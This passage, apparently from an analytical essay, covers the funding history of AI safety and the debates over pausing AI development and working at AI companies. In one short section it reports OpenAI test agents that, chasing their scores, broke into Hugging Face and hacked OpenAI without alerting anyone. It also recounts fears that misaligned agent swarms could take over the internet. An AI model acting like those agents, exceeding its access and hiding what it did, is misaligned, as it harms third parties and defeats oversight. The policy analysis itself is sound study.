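| Recipient and start date | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2016 | $0.5 million | 1 year | $0.5 million |
| OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million | 3 years | $10 million |
| MIRI, 2017 | $3.75 million | 3 years | $1.25 million |
| MIRI, 2019 | $2.65 million | 2 years | $1.3 million |
| Redwood Research, 2021 to 2023 | $25.4 million | 3 years | $8.5 million |

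Redwood Research, which tests safety methods on machine-learning models, is a fairer comparison with MIRI than OpenAI is, because Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI mainly to gain influence over it. The comparison is still imperfect, since Open Philanthropy had more money to give by 2021, and MIRI received a larger grant of about $7.7 million over two years in 2020.

### Cryptocurrency and the FTX Future Fund

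Part of that 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Many cryptocurrency holders were young programmers who read the same forums as people in the field, which gave them a reason to like it, and they could be very generous when prices were high. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI digital tokens worth about $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave it about $4.4 million. Buterin also gave the Future of Life Institute, then a small charity, tokens that the institute valued at about $665 million.

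Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the exchange FTX, planned to give regularly. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and by August had made named grants totalling $18.7 million for AI safety, including $6.6 million to Redwood. A wider estimate puts the total at about $32 million. The $18.7 million alone is as much as SFF gave away in all of 2022.

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the Future Fund's grants stopped and some recipients had to give money back. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Some accounts compare the $18.7 million with a pledge of about $160 million, which exaggerates how much AI safety lost because the Future Fund also supported work on pandemics and other causes.

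The collapse left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy for a while and made recipients wary. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

### What the yearly totals show

The most detailed public history of this money is a dataset that one researcher compiled in 2026, covering 323 events and 129 actors between 2005 and June 2026. The table gives its totals for some years.

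| Year | Open Philanthropy | SFF |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million | |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | |
| 2017 | $43.2 million | |
| 2021 | $81.7 million | $19.4 million |
| 2023 | about $46 million | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | about $28 million | $24.0 million |

The OpenAI grant accounts for most of the 2017 peak. Without it, that year's total is $13.2 million, still twice the 2016 figure. The 2021 peak is larger and includes $9.4 million for Redwood. The fall after 2023 may not be real, because the researcher used a different method for 2024 and Open Philanthropy's own figure for that year was about $50 million.

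Funding for AI governance, meaning research and advocacy on how to regulate AI, rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $3.6 million in 2021 and $18.4 million in 2023. These figures seem to leave out the largest governance grant of the period, the $55 million over five years that Open Philanthropy committed in 2019 to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Spread evenly, that grant would be $11 million a year, about three times the total recorded for 2021. Governance funding therefore probably grew earlier, and less steeply, than the 46-fold increase in these figures suggests.

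Governments became major funders of the field in 2023. Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and later funded an alignment research programme. Britain's research agency ARIA followed with £59 million for a project on safeguards. Canada, Australia, the European Union and the United States also set up institutes or programmes. One researcher concluded that government funding overtook philanthropy in about 2023.

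Governments account for more of the money announced from 2023 on than private donors do, but not over the whole period, for which the itemised figures add up to about $339 million from governments and $415 million from private donors. These totals combine funding that differs in duration and use. They include the full amounts of Canada's 50 million Canadian dollars, which covers five years, and Australia's 29.9 million Australian dollars, which covers four. A foundation's grant usually goes to an outside group, while much government money pays civil servants to test AI systems. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which suggests that ministers were paying for something a little different from what Tallinn or Moskovitz wanted to fund.

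The dataset has other limits. One person chose what to include and searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones, so the number of events is a poor measure of how much was happening. The dataset dates MIRI to 2005, when it turned towards the risks of AI, rather than to its founding in 2000. It records almost no money before 2014, although Thiel and Tallinn were already giving by then. It counts grants but not endowments, so Buterin's $665 million does not appear as a single sum. Another public database tracks $2.8 billion, nearly four times as much, but it includes many grants for animal welfare and some rough guesses.

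When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it reorganised its work into 13 themed funds that other donors can join, to rely less on Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Estimates of its total giving to all causes since 2014 differ widely. An Associated Press story published by KSL in November 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, puts the total at more than $8 billion, while a comparison in Transformer early that year implied about $4 billion. Coefficient Giving is unlikely to have given away another $4 billion in nine months, so the two figures probably cover different things.

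### The Anthropic fortune

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The company has promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, and it matches employees' share donations, at up to three for one for longer-serving staff. About half of its employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

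| Source | Estimated value | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion at the offer price | The founders can change their minds |
| Public Benefit Fund | about $80 billion at $95 a share | Anthropic owns the fund and decides where the money goes |
| Company's matching shares | about $53 billion | Staff must first make their gifts |
| Staff pledges | about $23 billion | Staff must keep their word |

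The last three figures are TechCrunch estimates reported in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The four figures total $268 billion. Anthropic has said that roughly 20% of its shares would serve the public, which is a similar sum, about $300 billion at the offer valuation. These are paper values, and the shares fell below their $83 offer price within a week of listing. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

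Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. If 1% did, that would be about $2.7 billion, more than three times the total of all the grants in the dataset. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment is $200 million for research on how AI affects workers. Anthropic has said that the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political donations, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

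Anthropic employees' links to effective altruism make AI safety a likely beneficiary of their donations. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* counted nearly 30 of them registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. According to a Financial Times count cited in Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, more than 60 current and former employees have promised at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can, a group that MacAskill co-founded. But Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so the known effective altruists are a small minority, and the Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement.

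People began acting on the money before it arrived. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, of the biosecurity group SecureBio, reasoned that if a great deal of money was about to reach the charities he cared about, he would do more good by giving sooner. Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving urged organisations to prepare for press attention and to invest early in "high-integrity conduct".

Others doubt that the sums will turn into grants that quickly. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have given away nearly everything, though he expects AI's new donors to feel more urgency. Kumar Garg, who matches funders with scientific projects, said spending charitable money well is hard.

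### Did one donor narrow the research?

People in the field have long suspected that Open Philanthropy's preferences decided which research survived, and its review of MIRI supports that suspicion. Advised by four machine-learning researchers, Open Philanthropy judged that MIRI's theoretical approach had little promise and gave it a third of the yearly sum that would have let it grow quickly. No other donor was likely to make up the difference, and young researchers choosing a subject could see which kinds of work were getting funded.

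Later events weaken the case. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a larger grant, partly because it wanted someone to pursue research that others were neglecting. By 2020 MIRI was spending over four times as much as in 2015, and its secret programme still failed. Agent foundations also received more money per paper than most subjects in the dataset, though this may only mean that its researchers seldom posted papers under that name.

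By 2023 SFF was giving almost as much as Open Philanthropy. Mechanistic interpretability grew from about 69 papers in 2021 to 657 in 2025 with only about $1 million in itemised grants. Companies and investors paid for much of that work, and the start-up Goodfire raised $50 million for it. Charities are unlikely to have narrowed a subject that grew so fast with so little of their money. Open Philanthropy probably had the most power around 2016, when the field was tiny and MIRI had few other funders to ask.

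### Did money follow ideas?

The funding seems to have followed arguments rather than created a fashion. Karnofsky changed his mind after a book and a conference, and MIRI got its larger grant after one researcher read one result. Evaluations, which test AI systems for dangerous abilities, fit the same pattern. METR and Apollo Research were at work by 2023, but the dataset has no itemised grants for evaluations before 2024. From then on it lists about $97 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025.

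Open Philanthropy's $55 million, by contrast, created a Georgetown think tank with dozens of posts before there was much research on AI policy for it to build on. Governance money also ran ahead of governance papers in the dataset. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because policy groups mostly write reports and brief officials, which a count of scientific papers leaves out.

Funders also steered the field by paying to bring people into it. Training programmes, student groups and similar work account for about $326 million, or 43% of the itemised grants, although that total includes the British taskforce. Many people in the field credit programmes that Open Philanthropy paid for with shaping their careers. A donor who funds a summer fellowship helps decide who gets the chance, which questions their mentors set, and how many people are working on AI safety when a new idea turns up, though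 not what the graduates will discover. This influence may have mattered more to the field than any single research grant.

### Did donors' company ties soften criticism?

Several of the field's main donors have owned part of a company that the field is supposed to watch. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, who invested through FTX and a sister firm, were all early investors in Anthropic. Staff also move between the funders and Anthropic. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, now works there. Joe Carlsmith, who led research at Open Philanthropy on how much is at stake with advanced AI, left in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Carlsmith (2025) said in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he had shown the essay to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, and that he was speaking only for himself.

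Funding could influence a tester's findings even if the funder never gives an order. Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion in a company's shares and also gives $50 million a year to the group that tests the company's models. If a damning report cut the share price by 10%, the foundation would lose $1 billion, 20 times its annual grant to the tester. The tester's director would know this and might soften the report without being asked.

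In September 2026 a writer named Kevin Bass accused METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, of a conflict of interest. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes his claim that METR ultimately depends on Moskovitz's Anthropic stake, though Protos had not checked it. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved the stake into an unnamed nonprofit in early 2025, and later estimated it at no more than 0.8% of the company. That would be worth at most $12 billion at the offer valuation.

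Moskovitz replied that the shares were all in the couple's foundation and brought them no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation. METR refuses money from AI companies, though it accepts large amounts of free access to their models for testing. The replies address personal enrichment and METR's rule addresses direct payment, but neither removes the incentive in the example, because a foundation can want its shares to rise for the sake of the causes it supports. However, Bass did not show that METR had softened any finding, so the charge is only about appearances.

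The older evidence is a little stronger. Open Philanthropy had a seat on OpenAI's board, which gave it an obvious reason to raise its concerns in private. Influential people also pressed Habryka to delete posts criticising OpenAI, but he did not say that donors were behind the requests.

Financial ties did not always prevent conflict or criticism. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that had helped to create it, just as the company's shares were making its friends rich. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, yet it published a detailed account of Anthropic's ties to effective altruism and disclosed its own. MIRI took Open Philanthropy's money for years, and Yudkowsky kept attacking both the funder and the AI companies.

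These critics may be the ones who felt free to speak, and people who kept quiet to protect a grant would not appear in the record. A better test would compare what evaluators with and without such donors conclude about the same model. Six METR staff now work inside Anthropic under an agreement that lets them publish without the company's veto, so there should soon be enough reports to make that comparison.

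## Should the field try to slow or stop AI development?

Before late 2022, few people in AI safety argued publicly for slowing AI down, although many in the field thought AI might kill everyone. Wei Dai was an exception. Most insiders thought a slowdown was impossible, because too many companies and countries stood to gain from going ahead. They also feared that asking for one would alienate AI researchers just as some of them were starting to take safety seriously. And they expected that if careful developers slowed down, careless ones would overtake them.

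The community rarely criticised AGI companies for anything else, either. In *What just happened?*, Ngo found very few public discussions of the subject from before ChatGPT, apart from Scott Alexander's and Ben Hoffman's objections to OpenAI and a few replies. He describes a large group of people who justified their choices by their effect on how AGI would turn out, and who almost never objected when others misused such arguments.

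### How the argument became public

In December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Katja Grace published an essay called "Let's think about slowing down AI". Grace runs AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers. She pointed out that people who feared AI would cause a catastrophe had spent years planning to build a safer system first, and had barely considered how to dissuade anyone from building a dangerous one.

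She answered those who thought restraint impossible with a list of valuable technologies that people had slowed or given up, including human cloning, the genetic engineering of embryos, nuclear power and geoengineering. She also questioned the comparison with an arms race. The winner of an ordinary arms race gets a weapon, but if AI would probably kill whoever built it first, racing makes sense only for someone who thinks a rival's AI is much more likely to go wrong. On the worry about alienating researchers, an AI Impacts survey that year found that nearly half of the machine-learning researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

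Grace's list shows that restraint is possible. But few of the technologies on it promised as much money or military power as AI, so a country that went ahead with cloning had much less to gain than one that goes ahead with AI.

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter asked only for research. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published another, asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter proposed that developers and outside experts use the time to write shared safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

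No major developer paused after the March 2023 open letter called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Musk, who had signed it, started xAI the same year. But the risk of extinction from AI had become a respectable subject. In May, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that said reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

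Amodei still thinks that a six-month pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good reason to think that researchers would have learned little in those six months, but a weaker reason not to have tried a pause. Developers who had agreed on how to stop in 2023 would have known how to do it later, when Amodei himself wanted them to slow down.

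### Stop until somebody knows how to build it safely

Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little and did not sign it. In *Time* magazine that month he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He wanted a treaty to enforce the halt, and governments willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules.

A year earlier he had sounded as if he had given up. On 1 April 2022 he announced, half as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". He thought survival so unlikely that he proposed measuring success in units of dignity, with a project earning one unit for doubling the odds of survival, even if they stayed close to zero. He also warned readers against desperate or unethical schemes, which he expected to fail and make matters worse.

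ChatGPT gave MIRI a reason to try to persuade policymakers and the public. MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that policymakers and others had become much more willing to discuss extinction, which offered "a glimmer of hope". MIRI put policy first, public communication second and research third. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

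Newer groups have campaigned for similar things. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to organise protests and lobby for a treaty. ControlAI, based in London, lobbies politicians and has proposed a 20-year ban on superintelligence.

The best argument for a ban starts from the claim that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that the first serious failure would be permanent. If so, it makes little difference who builds it or how careful they are. Governments would have a self-interested reason to join a ban, because a failure would kill their own citizens too. Advanced chips are also hard to make and easy to count, so inspectors could monitor them.

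Supporters of a slowdown or halt have tried to work out the details. The AI Futures Project published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. MIRI's governance researchers drafted a treaty in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, probably fewer than GPT-4 needed. It would also require anyone with more than 16 top-end chips in one cluster to register them.

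The main objection concerns those low limits. Training methods improve every year, so to keep working a ban has to cover smaller and smaller computers and restrict research as well. Each year of delay also makes cheating easier for any country that hides a data centre. Someone who puts the danger at 90% might accept inspections on that scale, but someone who puts it at 2% would find them absurd. The campaigners are therefore asking governments to share most of their pessimism as well as adopt their policy.

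### Conditional limits

A more modest proposal was for companies to stop development only when they encountered a specified danger. METR developed this idea, called a responsible scaling policy, and Anthropic adopted the first one in September 2023.

Anthropic's original policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. If the company could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment. For example, if tests showed that a new model could help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to protect the model against theft and misuse to a set standard before going further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that the system required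 it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its safety procedures.

Paul Christiano, whose organisation had housed METR, defended responsible scaling policies in October 2023 as a step that companies would take. He thought a long, well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk much further if the world were united behind it, but that it was not. Evan Hubinger, who had moved from MIRI to Anthropic, argued that these policies were a better kind of pause because they set out what would trigger a stop and what would end it, and because a company would find it easier to promise to stop before it had a valuable model to give up.

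Critics of responsible scaling policies replied that the companies were setting their own limits and could rewrite them. They also disliked the name, which implied that scaling was responsible.

The policies had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a dangerous weapon. GovAI says such frameworks also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

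On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. In a statement quoted in Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026), the company argued that if one developer stopped while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic had expected the industry to agree more about the risks than it did. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". A board member likened the old policy to tying the company to the mast.

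Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the automatic pause with recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and regular risk reports that outsiders review. An appendix covers how Anthropic's actions will depend on its competitors.

Anthropic's reasoning is defensible, and it may be right if its rivals are less careful. But everyone knew about competitors in 2023. Such a promise is meant to hold when the company later wants to break it, and Anthropic dropped it when keeping it looked like a disadvantage. Critics had predicted this weakness. The episode is evidence against relying on voluntary promises by single companies, but much weaker evidence against writing the same conditions into law.

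### The plan of 2024

Responsible scaling policies were part of a larger plan. One of the people who wrote the blog post that introduced them described it in *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts from early that year. As the author had understood it in mid-2024, the plan had three stages:

1. Buy time, mainly through voluntary conditional commitments and agreed red lines. A less attractive alternative was for a careful company to win the race by many months and spend its lead on safety.
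2. Build AI strong enough to do useful research but not too strong to control. The alignment methods could be makeshift, as long as they held for models that made researchers two or three times as productive.
3. Use that AI labour to find the technical and political solutions that people lacked.

The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI in the near future, but that governments and companies might agree to stop once the danger was obvious. It also assumed that people had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment by themselves. Supporters put a lot of effort into Anthropic, evaluations, and methods that worked on existing models. They put the least into the last stage, where many hoped to "wing it".

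A reader who knew the period objected that this was the plan of people around the Constellation office, and that Lightcone had been trying to keep other plans alive. This is fair, since MIRI and PauseAI had rejected the plan's first assumption, but the plan does describe where much of the money and talent went.

*Have we already lost?* lists several things that had gone wrong by 2026. OpenAI's and DeepMind's safety policies were substantially less strict than Anthropic's, and many other companies' policies never mentioned withdrawing a model. Anthropic had also loosened its own policy. AI was improving so fast that it might realistically automate almost all coding by 2028. The most ambitious research programmes, including efforts to fully understand the inner workings of neural networks, had not produced major results. The American government openly opposed "AI safety".

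Anthropic had also gone from employing the largest share of the field's talent to employing most of it, weighted by skill. The author thought the community hardly existed independently of Anthropic any more, so it would share any mistake Anthropic made. Several readers called this exaggerated, especially for policy and public campaigning. One accepted it for technical work, because many worrying behaviours appear only in the largest models, which outsiders often cannot study.

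*Have we already lost?* gives several reasons to think that the field had not lost. Almost nobody wants to die because of a misaligned AI, and American voters distrusted the industry, though mostly over jobs and electricity. Government testing institutes had survived. Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI, so a plan that relied on Anthropic having a lead had become more plausible. Makeshift alignment methods had lasted longer than some people expected, and nobody had yet seen AI systems develop consistent goals of their own or deliberately sabotage a laboratory's work.

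Those last grounds for hope soon weakened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Some agents had also hacked OpenAI itself without alerting anyone. The agents seem to have been pursuing their test scores rather than an ambition of their own, so the incident is not quite the evidence the author had said was missing. But it made it harder to argue that the makeshift methods were working.

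### Would alarmed governments build it themselves?

A year earlier, Ben Landau-Taylor had argued in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) that trying to alert politicians would backfire. He wrote that if campaigners convinced the American government that AI was the key to humanity's future, it would fund military development, as he said it had done with every powerful new technology for a century, rather than regulate AI to a halt.

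He thought the community had already made this mistake with the founders of the AI companies. In 2013 he had asked two of the community's leaders, including the head of MIRI at the time, why raising awareness would help when it might speed up the research they feared. By his account, both agreed that it easily could but did not explain why the benefits would outweigh that risk.

Landau-Taylor also questioned what delay would achieve. He thought American institutions had been getting less competent for decades, so a government that faced AGI in 2032 might handle it worse than one that faced it in 2027. He argued that because nobody knew when AGI would arrive, nobody could tell whether a delay would move it to a better or worse time. He favoured repairing universities, companies and government departments instead, which would help whenever AGI arrived.

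Most advocates of delay mainly want time for alignment research, which the argument about institutions does not address. Results in mathematics or engineering are not lost when a government declines. Delay could still do harm if politics worsened faster than research improved, but Landau-Taylor did not compare the two rates.

His prediction about military programmes is stronger. The atomic bomb supports it, and the history of biological weapons supports it in part, because the United States built an offensive programme before renouncing it in 1969. That case also shows that a government can give up a weapon it already has. In September 2026 an official Defense Department post promised that the country would "continue to be AI DOMINANT", according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*. But commercial competition and rivalry with China gave the government reasons of its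 own to make that promise, so it is hard to tell how much campaigners contributed.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Until 2026 most people at the leading companies favoured continuing development with safeguards. Amodei has given the fullest defence of that position. He argues that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He also argues that if careful companies refuse to build AI, authoritarian governments may build it first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he says the danger depends on how developers build AI, so he rejects the idea of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

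Recruitment helps drive the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and Amodei says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. But he concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei said that safeguards were no longer enough and that companies had to slow down. Days earlier, a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic had set off arguments inside the companies. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that staff were urging executives to pause and that Altman had told OpenAI's employees he was willing to slow down alongside rivals.

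Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. And he feared that a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

- Every leading company would let independent evaluators work inside it with the access of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
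- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, and would take the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

Amodei believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels, used well, could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models. He also wanted to keep advanced chips away from China so that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

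Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed within about a day. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and Altman added that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had already paused training of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. So a company could pause alone, at least briefly, and remain competitive.

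Critics objected to the proposal for different reasons. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, asked why companies needed new laws to stop them from building superintelligence when they could decide not to. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by any other name". Within ten days, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit claiming that the companies had coordinated a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, wanted far more than Amodei did, including an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

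Governments were reluctant to slow AI development. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China called the idea a "Cold War playbook". The two governments did take some smaller steps. By November the White House had issued an accord favouring embedded evaluators, and the US and China had agreed to a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

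Amodei then outlined legislation that would include audits, evaluators and limits on AI's ability to improve itself. He still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Others doubted that Anthropic wanted governments to be able to make that decision. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin criticised a draft federal bill that he said the company had been quietly circulating. By his account, only the Commerce Secretary could ask for a halt to training, and only from one court in Washington. The government would have to prove an imminent danger and show that no milder measure would work, and any order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin thought it unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction the following year would meet the standard. A company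 that considers a slowdown essential has good reason to want officials to be able to order one, so the draft, if he described it correctly, fits badly with the essay.

### Should careful people stop alone?

Amodei's plan relied on other companies joining in, but some people thought that anyone who believed AI might kill everyone should stop at once, whatever others did. That autumn Scott Alexander criticised this view in his LessWrong essay "Against SURA" (short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness").

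Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quoted Alexander's definition of SURA in his reply. Under SURA, companies that take alignment seriously would stop even if they expected the race to continue without them. Their worried employees would resign, including those who work on safety and those who think their employer is better than its rivals. Governments that understand the danger would ban or heavily restrict AI even if other countries went ahead. Alexander complained that SURA came with no plan for what to do if the race went on.

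Alexander divided strategies into two groups. Plan A is a worldwide pause, which he supports as the best outcome. Plan C covers everything people would do if a pause never came. Under Plan C, the careful companies would try to stay ahead, agree to pause among themselves at the critical moment, and spend their lead on safety. They would patch together alignment methods until AI could take over the research, much as in the plan of 2024. Alexander thought Plan A would probably not happen, and that in many of the futures where humanity survives, Plan C would be the reason. He argued that if the careful companies stopped and the careful employees resigned, the least careful people would be in charge when Plan C was needed most.

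An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a worldwide pause has a 20% chance of happening and would give humanity a 90% chance of survival. A SURA campaign would raise the chance of a pause to 30% but weaken Plan C, because careful people would leave the companies. The table compares someone who is optimistic about Plan C with someone who is not.

| | Survival under Plan C | Overall survival without SURA | Survival under weakened Plan C | Overall survival with SURA |
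|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 70% | 74% | 50% | 62% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 26% | 5% | 30.5% |

The optimist and the pessimist agree on how likely the campaign is to bring about a pause, but the optimist's estimates imply that the campaign does harm, while the pessimist's imply that it helps. The optimist would support it only if it raised the chance of a pause above 60%.

Alexander's own estimates resemble the optimist's. He puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks that a really good version of Plan C would work at least 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

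Mowshowitz granted that a worldwide pause might never come and that people would then need a fallback, which he called Alexander's strongest point. He also agreed that SURA would damage the fallback if everyone who cared about safety followed it completely, but nobody expected that. He argued that a few more resignations and public warnings would probably help the campaign for a pause, and that reasonable versions of them might even help Plan C. If so, the table's survival figure for Plan C would not fall, and both the optimist and the pessimist should favour the campaign. Alexander believed the rationalist and effective altruist communities had agreed on SURA, but Mowshowitz denied this and thought the full version was rare.

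A disagreement about alignment underlies this dispute. In Mowshowitz's account, Alexander thinks that AI models inherit some human virtue because they learn by imitating people. Mowshowitz strongly disagrees. He thinks makeshift methods might work but sees several routes to a 90% chance of disaster. The methods could fail, or the companies could carry them out badly. Even a successful company would have to decide what to do with aligned superintelligences, and he argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that no company has a good answer. Apart from not building them, every alternative he knows of to letting the AIs take charge seems to him worse or unstable.

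They also disagree about whether building such a system is wrong in itself. Mowshowitz rejects the defence that someone else would build it anyway. Someone who shares this view might refuse to help even if the calculation favoured Plan C, so better forecasts alone would not settle the disagreement.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, generalised the moral objection. Alexander had long argued for "asymmetric weapons", methods such as honest debate that work better for people who are right. Buterin thought that racing to build AI first works equally well for anyone who believes they are the good side, so Plan C amounted to the same thing as the nationalist plan for America to win, even though Alexander had thought about it far more carefully. According to Ben Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander replied that he had put a pause by every government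 first and a pause among the careful companies second. He accepted that those companies might fail to pause.

Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objected that Alexander had chosen the weakest version of stopping alone. Under Irving's version, one leading company would announce that it had stopped training more capable models, move those staff to alignment and products, and invite others to join. It would resume training if they did not. This avoids most of the damage Alexander feared, because the careful company keeps its people and its place near the front. Irving admitted that the company would have to judge from ambiguous signs whether its rivals were really following, and companies seldom act on that kind of evidence. He also thought that one company could pause more easily than several, since it could define the pause to suit its own teams.

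His proposal weakens the claim that a company stopping on its own must ruin the fallback, but its supporters still need a company willing to go first. In February, Anthropic, the most likely candidate, had given up its promise to do something similar.

Alexander later looked for ways staff could slow their companies without leaving. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, he argued that negotiations between employee groups get less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies, so workers could make deals that executives cannot. For example, OpenAI's managers might want to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor because they fear that Anthropic will do it first. Staff at both companies could agree to strike if either one tried. He admitted that such a deal might be legally borderline, and that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build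 the model. For those who preferred to leave, he recommended getting legal advice first and making their reasons public. Either way, he urged them to hurry, because AI might start to replace AI researchers as early as 2027, which would weaken any threat to strike.

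## Should people who fear AGI work for the companies building it?

In his advice to company staff, Scott Alexander assumes that people who fear AGI already work at the companies building it. Many do, and people in the field have argued for years about whether they should have taken the jobs.

### The case for joining

The usual argument for joining is that employees gain influence and access to the largest models, which outsiders often cannot study. They can argue about how the company trains those models and when it sells them. If everyone who fears AGI refuses the safety jobs, the company may hire people who care less or leave the work undone.

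Joe Carlsmith explained his choice at length when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help write Claude's "model spec", the document that sets out how the AI should behave. Carlsmith thought a leading AI company was better placed than anyone else to study the newest models and share the results, set safety practices for others to copy, and give governments credible evidence of danger. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, though he distrusted any argument that relied on it doing them at a crippling cost to its business.

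He weighed this against the harm. Anthropic adds to the race, may bring AGI closer, and may itself build a system that goes wrong. He judged that it probably does more good than harm, partly because he thought the AI industry would be worse without Anthropic. He admitted that this comparison can mislead, because Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing something else, perhaps something more useful.

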